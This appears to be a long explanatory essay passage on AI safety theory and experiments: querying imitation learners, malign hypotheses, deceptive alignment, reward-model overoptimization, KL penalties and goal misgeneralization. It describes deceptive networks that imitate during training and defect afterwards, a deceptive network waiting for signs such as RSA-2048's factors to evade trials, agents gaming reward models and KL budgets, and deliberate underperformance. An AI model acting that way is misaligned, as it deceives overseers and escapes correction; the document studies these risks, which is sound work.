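For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the bound is 3.3 + 100, or about 103 queries. Christiano's case with 1,000 hypotheses has the same δ, but nearly all the weight is on hypotheses that recommend the catastrophic action, so ε is 0.999 and the bound rises to about 999. Kosoy's algorithm needs fewer queries when ε is small because a single hypothesis that disagrees early on cannot trigger a query by itself.

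Christiano accepted that this settled the number of queries for mentors who always act predictably. For mentors who act partly at random, he expected the number to grow with the square of ε/δ, which would mean about 10,000 queries in the example.

Kosoy had to assume that any learner using only non-malign hypotheses is safe, though she had pointed out earlier in the discussion that a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each comes from a different harmless hypothesis. She also assumed that querying is never less safe than acting, and said that people should question this. If pressure is rising in the plant and the mentor takes an hour to answer, waiting could cause the accident.

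### How large could the ratio be?

The number of queries to the mentor now depends on ε/δ. Under the usual simplicity prior, this ratio is around 1,000 if the shortest true model is 10 bits longer than the shortest malign one. Christiano gave significant probability to a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ or more. A ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ means about 10³⁰ queries, which would take a mentor answering a billion every second about 40 trillion years.

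A difference of 100 bits would not surprise Christiano if the models were a trillion bits long, because it would be only a ten-billionth of their length. He thought it would be more surprising if the shortest models of each kind had almost exactly the same length.

Cohen's best guess was that the true model is shorter than a malign one. A malign model has to predict what the mentor would do and also decide when to depart from it. If the designers could extract the part that predicts the mentor, they would have an honest model simpler than the whole. Christiano objected that a part is not always simpler than the whole, because a short program can generate a much longer one and then run it. The honest model of the mentor might be the long program, and a malign reasoner might be the short one that generates it.

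Cohen also pointed out that the number of queries depends on how many malign models there are, not directly on their weight. A single malign model with a million times the weight of the true model still takes only one query to stop. Christiano answered that if the shortest malign model is 100 bits shorter than the true one, there should be around 2¹⁰⁰ malign models simpler than the true one, because there are that many ways to add 100 meaningless bits to the shortest one.

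A malign hypothesis might also be short for another reason. A hypothesis has to describe both how the world works and where in the world its data come from, and the second part can take many bits. In 2016 Christiano argued that a hypothesis about intelligent beings might save some of those bits, because such beings would choose to imitate data from places where predictions have important consequences. The hypothesis would then only have to specify which of those important places is the right one.

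Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply that an honest hypothesis can make the same saving by specifying that the data come from an important place, without specifying that any beings chose it. They argue that this hypothesis must be simpler because it leaves out the beings and their motives. They add that if the version with the beings were simpler, people ought to believe it about their own lives. The reply is plausible, but it assumes that "important" has a short description that does not mention anyone who cares about the place. Neither Cohen and Hutter nor Christiano gave bit counts.

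Kosoy proposed changing the prior instead. She conceded that a malign hypothesis might need a much shorter description of where the data come from. Her prior would give every hypothesis a large fixed allowance for that part, so a shorter description would no longer bring an advantage. She thought it should be possible to turn this into a theorem. Christiano found the approach "scary" because the designers would have to get the prior almost exactly right, and he expected flaws besides this one. Nobody in the discussion showed how to measure ε/δ for a realistic prior, so the estimates of a few queries and of 10³⁰ both rest on intuitions about description length.

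Christiano also asked how many queries it would take to keep the imitator's risk of catastrophe within a small margin of the mentor's. He guessed at least one divided by the margin, so at least 100 queries for a margin of 1%. Cohen believed his approach could achieve such a margin but had not proved it. The closest bound he had contained a constant of about 40 and depended on w. He was 75% confident that this gap was due to the proof and not the algorithm.

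### An imitator is no better than its mentor

Even if the number of queries is practical, safe imitation gives people an agent that acts like a person who is already available. Adam Shimi, another commenter, argued that if any other kind of AI can be superhuman, people will have a massive incentive to abandon imitation, and Cohen agreed completely. Cohen and Hutter had made the same comparison in their 2020 paper, where they wrote that the pessimistic agent is valuable mainly because it could plausibly outperform some mentors by a significant margin.

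The limit applies more to the quality of decisions than to the amount of work. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that imitators can beat people by carrying out human actions faster and more reliably. It says imitation is unlikely to compete in the long term, but suggests that imitators could serve as research assistants and help with other alignment work. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes asking a model to predict people it has never seen, such as experts who might exist under certain conditions. The model could then produce work that no known human could, but only if some conceivable human could produce it.

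Another proposal is to build better mentors in rounds. A person works with several copies of an imitator, a new imitator learns to copy the whole team, and the process repeats. Cohen thought his bounds would carry over from one round to the next but grow. If each round has a 0.1% chance of losing the true model, the chance over ten rounds is about 1%. Kosoy thought a smaller α could offset this with limited drawbacks.

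Designers can also let an agent pursue a reward but penalize it for departing from a purely predictive model. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, say that all the leading language models of the time were built this way. They show that the penalty becomes unreliable when the predictive model is a Bayesian imitator of a trusted policy.

For example, suppose the mentor would never press the button, but the imitator still gives a weight of 0.1% to a model in which the mentor would. A plain Bayesian average then gives pressing a probability of 0.001. The usual penalty for pressing with certainty is the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9, multiplied by a strength the designers choose. A large enough reward outweighs that penalty, though the penalty would be infinite if it were measured against the real mentor. Cohen and colleagues propose to replace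 "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The querying imitator fits this rule, because it gives pressing a probability of 0 as long as it keeps one model in which the mentor would never press. The agent could then look for the highest-reward actions among those that have a probability above 0 in every kept model.

### Would an ordinary imitator be safe anyway?

Most imitation learners have no rule for querying. In a 2025 *AI Magazine* article, Cohen and Hutter argue that even a very advanced learner without one would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept its extinction if they did. An advanced imitator should imitate humans well, and one that took control and let everyone die would be a very poor imitation of any human.

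The argument assumes that the imitator keeps imitating well, which a malign hypothesis would prevent. Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments that something inside an imitator, or the imitator's own idea of what it is imitating, could turn it against people. These include Christiano's argument about intelligent beings and the deceptive-alignment argument, which they adapt from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and others. In the latter, training produces a neural network containing a part with its own goal. That part makes the network imitate well during training so that training will not change it, then pursues its goal once the network is in use.

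Cohen and Hutter first answer that this part would need very specific beliefs: that it is running on a computer on Earth, that its outputs during training affect how its parameters change, and that its later outputs will affect the world. They argue that nothing in the task of imitation leads to these beliefs. Training favours a part only for helping with the current prediction, so the part has no need to consider a world that continues after the next update. This answer is open to question for an imitator that learns from human writing, because that writing includes accounts of how people train AI systems. The imitator could learn these facts in order to predict text about them. Cohen and Hutter claim only that training gives it no reason to apply them to itself.

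The second answer is that the part with the goal contributes little during training. Another part of the network has to work out what a human would do, and the part with the goal only ever approves the result. Cohen and Hutter remark that a rock could do that. Training should therefore replace the part with something that always approves, or reuse its parameters to improve the imitation. The part could not easily prevent this, because each update changes many parameters at once and the part's only useful choice is to approve.

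They add that this is "not a knockdown argument". The argument depends on the design of the network, and it becomes more complicated if the same parameters both imitate the human and pursue the goal. Even then, they expect training to gradually remove whatever does not improve the imitation, just as a network that had learned to recognize both pictures and music would lose its skill with music if it were then trained only on pictures. They also note that the 2019 paper's examples were reinforcement learners, not imitators. They consider the risk from imitators small, "in stark contrast" to the risk from agents that learn to plan for reward over the long term, and they want regulators to restrict the spread of such agents.

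## Do the guarantees carry over to trained neural networks?

The theorems describe agents that follow a written procedure exactly. Such an agent holds a list of hypotheses, updates their weights correctly, and plans or defers by a fixed rule. Most current AI systems are instead neural networks, whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train these networks by gradient descent, which changes the parameters in small steps that each slightly improve the output on some examples. The resulting network has no explicit list of hypotheses, so the proofs apply to it only if gradient descent does roughly what Bayesian updating does, or if designers find a substitute for the missing list.

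### One network instead of a list

Evan Hubinger raised this difference in 2021, in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. He first commented that Cohen had "assumed the entire inner alignment problem away". Hubinger had taken the Bayesian learner in the proof to be the finished AI system. In practice, designers cannot choose what sort of system training will produce, so a proof about a perfectly Bayesian system would not help them.

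Rohin Shah replied that the Bayesian learner stands for the training process, which selects among models of the mentor. Hubinger agreed and withdrew his comment. After reading the paper more thoroughly, he was "a lot more excited" about the research but still concerned about gradient descent.

Hubinger's main worry was that gradient descent is a local search, which moves repeatedly from one network to a slightly better one nearby and ends with a single network. He compared the result to the single hypothesis with the highest posterior weight. In the earlier chemical-plant example, the malign hypothesis M had ten times the weight of the true hypothesis H. A learner that keeps both asks the mentor because they disagree about the button, but a search that returns only the highest-weighted hypothesis returns M. The system then presses the button because it has no other hypothesis that disagrees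 with M.

Cohen doubted that a purely local search could lead to human-level science, because scientists have to compare many hypotheses. Hubinger answered that the search only has to find a network that does science, much as evolution produced human intelligence without being intelligent. Such a network might well compare many hypotheses internally, but it would use whatever rule training produced, and the theorems depend on the rule that the designers wrote.

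Paul Christiano pointed out that keeping many hypotheses also takes a lot of compute. Efficient algorithms probably run one hypothesis most of the time. Kosoy's rule for querying would multiply the compute needed to run the system by about ε/δ, which is also the ratio that limits the number of queries. At a ratio of 100, a developer would have to run about 100 networks to get the decisions of one.

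### Substitutes for the list

Kosoy called Hubinger's first objection "completely unfair". She argued that the inner alignment problem exists even for perfect Bayesian learners, and that the lack of a good mathematical theory of neural networks is a separate and broader problem. She also expected any effective learning algorithm to approximate Bayesian updating in that it should need few examples to learn whatever some rich prior makes likely. Hubinger agreed that gradient descent must be doing something approximately Bayesian, but replied that this does not provide error bounds.

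Kosoy offered several ways to apply confidence thresholds, her version of the method. Designers could train many networks from different random starting points, or add noise to the training, and have the system ask the mentor when the networks disagree. They could also train a second network to give the opposite answer to a particular question and compare how hard the two networks were to train. Suppose the plant's network predicts that the button will raise output. If a second network can learn to predict an explosion while fitting a thousand days of readings about as easily, the data don't show which prediction is right, and the system should ask the mentor.

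Hubinger objected that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike, and he cited evidence that larger networks vary even less. Another commenter, Vlad Mikulik, also worried that the models' errors would be correlated. Cohen agreed that an ensemble of networks trained for the same task might share errors. He claimed to have solved the problem only for idealized Bayesian reasoning.

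Kosoy's most detailed proposal was to train a network to be a careful predictor before it meets the real world. Designers would generate a large number of artificial worlds from simple random programs, and the network would practise in them. At each step it could ask for the answer, which scores 0, or make a prediction, which scores

1 − (1 − δ) · max (pᵢ + ε)/(qᵢ + ε).

Here pᵢ is the probability the network gives to outcome *i*, qᵢ is the true probability, and the maximum is over all outcomes. The designers choose the small constants δ and ε, which are unrelated to the ratio above. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, a perfect prediction scores 0.1, slightly better than asking, while a network that is certain of something impossible scores −89.9. The network therefore does best to predict only when it is nearly sure of the true probabilities. A treacherous error in an artificial world harms nobody.

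Kosoy estimated that if a network behaves well in *n* such worlds, each lasting as long as its later use, its chance of failing in that use is on the order of 1/*n*. Getting the risk down to one in a million would take about a million full-length trials. She admitted that this takes too many resources to be practical as it stands, but the amount needed does not grow exponentially. She also thought her formula was probably not quite right.

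Hubinger replied that a deceptive network can pass any number of trials if it waits for a sign that they are over. One such sign would be the factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody had factored. Designers cannot put the factors into a trial because they don't know them. Text from the internet would also reveal the year and provide many other clues. Kosoy answered that her network would see no such text in training, only artificial worlds.

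### Two agents that differ only in their goals

Kosoy then asked Hubinger for a simple mathematical model of his reasoning. He wrote down two agents that choose actions in the same way:

M_deceptive(x) = argmaxₐ E[Σ U_deceptive(sᵢ) | a]

M_aligned(x) = argmaxₐ E[Σ U_aligned(sᵢ) | a]

Given an input x, each agent picks the action *a* with the highest expected total utility over the states sᵢ that follow. The only difference is the utility function U. If K is the length of the shortest program for something, the shared planning machinery cancels out, and

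K(M_aligned) − K(M_deceptive) ≈ K(U_aligned) − K(U_deceptive).

A deceptive agent can have almost any goal, including a very simple one, because its best strategy is to behave well during training and pursue that goal later. The aligned agent behaves well only because of what its goal contains, so that goal has to describe everything the designers reward. Suppose the deceptive goal takes 20 bits to specify and the aligned goal takes 1,000. Under a prior that halves the weight for every extra bit, the deceptive agent starts with 2⁹⁸⁰ times the weight of the aligned one. Training never reduces this advantage, because both agents behave identically throughout it.

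The comparison depends on three assumptions. The first is that both agents are complete planners with an explicit goal, whereas a network might instead have learned a large collection of habits. The second is that a network that training finds easily is the same as one with a short program, which is at best roughly true. The third is that the deceptive agent can tell when training has ended.

Kosoy agreed that the model explains why agents go wrong when conditions change, but said that conditions would not change in her proposal. She was assuming realizability, which in a Bayesian setting lets designers treat the real world as one more draw from the prior that generated the artificial worlds. A deceptive agent then cannot tell when it has left training. Hubinger thought it was probably impossible to keep any competitive system from telling training from use. Kosoy replied that, in that case,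 his real doubt was about realizability. Cohen's theorem needs that assumption too, so the weak point would be the assumption rather than the difference between neural networks and Bayesian learners. Hubinger agreed that, on her definition, "that's where the difficulty is", and seriously questioned whether the assumption was of any practical use.

Their agreement depends on a strong reading of "realizability." In the theorems, the word means only that the true hypothesis has some weight above zero, and Hubinger had pointed out that this doesn't help much if a local search finds a deceptive network first. Kosoy's stronger reading answers this objection but is much harder for designers to satisfy, because they would have to generate artificial worlds so rich that a real one, with people and an internet in it, does not stand out.

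Ebtekar and Cohen are more hopeful about the link between the two kinds of learner. They cite recent studies suggesting that deep networks work well because they approximate Solomonoff induction, which is Bayesian prediction that weights every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. If so, developers might be able to build the Golden Handcuffs agent with existing techniques. Ebtekar and Cohen want experiments to test whether the agent can be both safe and useful on real tasks, and theory to predict whether a good result will hold elsewhere.

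However, a network could approximate Bayesian predictions very well and still lack the uncertainty that the guarantees depend on. For a 20-bit event, Theorem 11 relies on a hypothesis that has a few billionths of the total weight and differs from the truth only after something that has never happened. Ordinary training hardly tests whether a network has preserved this uncertainty.

### Reward models that disagree

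Experiments have tested simpler forms of pessimism, mostly on language models. Developers commonly show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Too much of this training leads to what researchers call overoptimization, where the scores keep rising while the answers get worse, because the language model has learned to write answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

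Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways to combine their scores. The first takes the mean. The second takes the lowest score, as a pessimistic agent would. The third penalizes disagreement by subtracting the variance of the five scores, multiplied by a constant, from their mean. The made-up scores below show the difference, with the constant set to 0.5.

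| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Bad answer that fools one model | 3.0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The mean favours the bad answer because one badly mistaken model outweighs four accurate ones. The two cautious methods favour the good answer.

To avoid the cost of human judges, Coste and colleagues used a much larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, as the measure of true quality. They also used it to label the training data, and in some runs they reversed a quarter of the labels because people often disagree about which answer is better. They first tested the ensembles by generating up to 12,500 answers to each question and keeping the one with the highest combined score. Neither cautious method overoptimized, but taking the mean did when a quarter of the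 labels were wrong. The ensembles improved final quality over a single reward model by up to about 30% with correct labels and 75% with a quarter reversed.

When Coste and colleagues instead trained the language model by reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the quality of the answers.

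These failures came from ignorance that the system could detect. The five models made different mistakes because they had different random seeds, so a wide spread in their scores was a usable warning.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested what happens when reward models' mistakes are not independent. They trained five language models from scratch with different seeds, then turned each into five reward models, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. On familiar data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For summaries of online posts, the largest ones agreed with human choices 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different initial training runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time.

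An ensemble benefits from such differences. When the summarizer generated many summaries and kept the one with the best reward score, that summary beat the original summarizer's in 85.3% of cases with a single reward model, 87.3% with five reward models from the same initial training run, and 90% with five from separate initial runs. Taking the lowest of the five scores generally worked less well than the other ways of combining them.

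Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits that the ensemble failed to stop, and found five. A model trained to be helpful began to format about half its answers as lists, although only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data had that format. When models were trained for summary quality, their summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the source. When models were trained for factual accuracy, their summaries became very short and left out numbers, since a summary that asserts little is rarely wrong. All the reward models in an ensemble gave these changes high scores, so the combined score was high too.

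Taking the lowest of the five scores cannot help here, because all five are too high. The reward models had not been trained on answers like these, and they all generalized in the same wrong way. Earlier work had found that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from that boundary, which is where optimization pushes a language model. One could fairly call the reward models ignorant, but their scores did not reveal it. The plan to seize the keyboard and hold up a picture of smiling operators would succeed for the same reason, because every hypothesis the agent kept rated the plan highly.

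Later researchers have mostly tried to reduce the computation that ensembles need or make their members more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several such designs, including ensembles whose members share most of one network and ensembles that average the parameters of several networks into one. It also notes that a single reward model, however well trained, can still inherit systematic biases.

### Searching for the worst case

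The members of an ensemble disagree only where their random seeds happen to make them. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, deliberately search for a disagreement. They begin with an ordinary reward model. In each round of further training, a language model writes 64 answers to a prompt and the reward model scores them. The training then lowers the score of the highest-scoring answer relative to a typical one, while still requiring the reward model to predict the human choices, so an answer keeps a high score only if the human data support it.

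Xu and colleagues' method resembles the adversary that Cohen proposed for the 2020 agent in an online summary, but it applies its search only to rewards. Ebtekar and Cohen cite this work as evidence that developers can train neural networks to be pessimistic.

In the main test, a model with about a billion parameters learned to summarize online posts, with or without a penalty for departing from the original model. A larger language model compared its summaries with human-written ones. The percentages show how often the larger model chose the smaller model's summary.

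| Reward model | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without the penalty, training on the ordinary reward model ruined the summaries, while training on the pessimistic reward model produced good ones even though the trained model had moved a long way from the original. The best pessimistic result was only 0.6 points above the ordinary method with its penalty, so pessimism mainly improved robustness. The gain was larger when the task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, where the true reward was known. The pessimistic method scored 98.3 out of 100 on this task, compared with 91.8 for the ordinary method with a penalty.

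Xu and colleagues also prove that their method does nearly as well as any policy of a certain kind that the human data cover, and the possible shortfall halves when the amount of data quadruples. The theorem again assumes realizability, meaning that the network can represent the true reward. Nobody knows whether this holds for what people want from a language model.

In principle, this search could find some of the errors that an ensemble misses. In the data that Eisenstein and colleagues used, lists were equally rare among preferred and rejected answers, so a reward model that gives lists low scores would fit the human choices about as well as one that gives them high scores. The search could therefore lower the score whenever the language model filled its answers with lists. The main results of Xu and colleagues do not show whether this happens, because they measure overall preference rather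 than particular habits. The experiments also used small models and fixed sets of human choices. The method can lower scores to reflect some hidden uncertainty, but only uncertainty that the network can represent.

### Close to the imitator, far from the person

The penalty for moving away from the original language model is also a safeguard, which designers hope will keep the system close to human behaviour. Cohen and colleagues show why a system can stay close to a model of human behaviour without staying close to human behaviour itself.

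The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. For an agent and an imitator, it is

KL(agent‖imitator) = Σ agent(a) · ln(agent(a) / imitator(a)),

where the sum is over actions *a*, and agent(a) and imitator(a) are the probabilities that the two give to that action. The unit is the nat. The order matters, because the sum counts an action only as often as the first policy takes it.

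Training an imitator makes KL(person‖imitator) small, and the penalty keeps KL(agent‖imitator) small. The designers want KL(agent‖person) to be small, but it can be infinite even when the other two are tiny. In the earlier example, the person never presses the button and the imitator presses it with probability 0.001, so KL(person‖imitator) is only about 0.001 nats. If the agent also presses it with probability 0.001, KL(agent‖imitator) is 0. But KL(agent‖person) is infinite, because the agent sometimes presses the button and the person never does.

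Cohen and colleagues prove that a reward-seeking agent can exploit this gap on a large scale. Their proof uses almost the same construction as Theorem 11, but here it works against the designers. For every model of the person, the imitator also includes a variant that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then does whatever earns the most reward. No data from before the event can distinguish the two. If it takes 60 extra bits to describe the event and the new behaviour, the variants keep at least 2⁻⁶⁰ of the imitator's total probability. After the event, the agent can follow them for the rest of its life for a total penalty of at most 60 bits, or about 42 nats. Over a million steps that is about 0.00004 nats per step, so designers who watched only the penalty per step would notice almost nothing.

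More training data hardly helps. As more simple events appear in the data, the simplest unprecedented event takes longer to describe, but the length of its description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They looked for the same effect in the language model Mixtral. The original model wrote a student's side of a conversation and also served as the imitator. The agent, a trained policy built on Mixtral, wrote the teacher's side. It received a reward between 0 and 1 for each student reply, based on how positive a small sentiment classifier rated the reply. The conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the agent's total distance from the imitator was limited to 10 or 20 nats.

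With a budget of 20 nats, the agent, acting as the teacher, learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing too, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used much of its budget on the first few empty turns. After that, the imitator also predicted more silence, so staying silent used very little of the remaining budget. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more replies and so more reward. With 10 nats, the agent behaved similarly but less consistently.

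Ten nats correspond to behaviour the imitator would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher would keep answering a troubled student with silence in even one of 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent's behaviour was further from that of real people than from that of the imitator. A separate language model compared transcripts and chose the untrained teacher over the 20-nat agent in 88.7% of cases, and over the 10-nat agent in 84.7%.

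The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence was simple and earned a high reward, but the experiment did not test the theory's claim that the highest-reward behaviour is simple in general. The researchers did only seven training runs and discarded one because the agent had learned too little. A commenter on an online post of Cohen and colleagues' paper suggested also comparing summaries of whole conversations, since behaviour that looks normal token by token may look strange as a whole. The commenter noted that a penalty for distance from the real person should catch this automatically, but that nobody can compute one.

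Here the imitator's ignorance did show up, in the small probabilities it gave to unlikely behaviour. An ordinary imitator combines its guesses about what a person might do, so an action can get some probability only because the imitator is uncertain, and the agent can exploit this to take that action. The conservative imitator from 2021 instead gives actions less probability when it is uncertain about them. As long as it keeps the true model of the person among those it considers, it never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. If the person opens a valve with probability 0.2 and the conservative imitator gives it 0.15, an agent that opens the valve for certain is 1.6 nats from the person and 1.9 from the imitator. Any agent within a given number of nats of this imitator is therefore within the same number of nats of the person.

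Nobody has been able to test this with a neural network, because there is no practical way to approximate the conservative imitator. Cohen and colleagues say an ensemble may be a step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to endorse one where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. The patterns that Eisenstein and colleagues found are a good reason for that reluctance.

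### Asking for help after the mistake

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested deferral itself in CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level with obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training but could be anywhere in the test levels. An agent trained this way learns to run to the right and often jumps straight over the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization because the agent has learned a goal that matched the intended one in training but not afterwards.

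A Bayesian agent like Kosoy's would have kept two hypotheses, that the coin earns the reward and that the right-hand wall does. Both fit the training levels, so the agent would have asked its mentor at the first level where they called for different actions. Trinh and colleagues examined whether a trained network does anything similar. Their mentor was a second agent trained on levels with the coin in random places. They ran each method on 1,000 levels.

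They first let the agent ask for help whenever it was uncertain which action to take, and they measured that uncertainty in five ways. All five improved on never asking, even when the agent asked very rarely. But the agent mostly asked after it had reached the right-hand wall and found no coin. It rarely asked when it came to the coin in the middle of a level, although the coin's position was the only thing that differed from training.

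The researchers then added a program that detects unusual observations, using either the picture on the screen or the agent's internal features, which are the numbers its network computes from the picture. This helped more, especially with the internal features. But asking for help at random moments did about as well as these detectors and clearly better than the five uncertainty rules, probably because random requests come early in the level, before the agent has passed the coin.

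To find out how well any rule could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs on the test levels themselves, only to decide when to ask. Both did far better than every other method. The program given the picture asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one given only the agent's internal features asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, because it had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was. The agent's features apparently did not represent the coin, since during training the agent could collect every reward by running right, without learning what a coin was.

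This problem also affects the theorems of Plaut and colleagues (Plaut co-wrote the CoinRun study too), because they assume that the agent can measure perfectly how similar two inputs are. If a network's features leave out the coin, a level with the coin in the middle looks just like a familiar one, and the agent has no reason to ask for help.

The CoinRun agent was ignorant in the sense that it lacked a concept, but it confidently pursued the wrong goal until it hit the wall. An agent that asks for help late in a game loses one coin, but the same agent in the chemical plant might press the button before asking.

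A trained system might also fail at a task it fully understands, for example by deliberately doing worse work than it could. A rule that makes it ask when it is unsure would not help, because the system would already know what to do.
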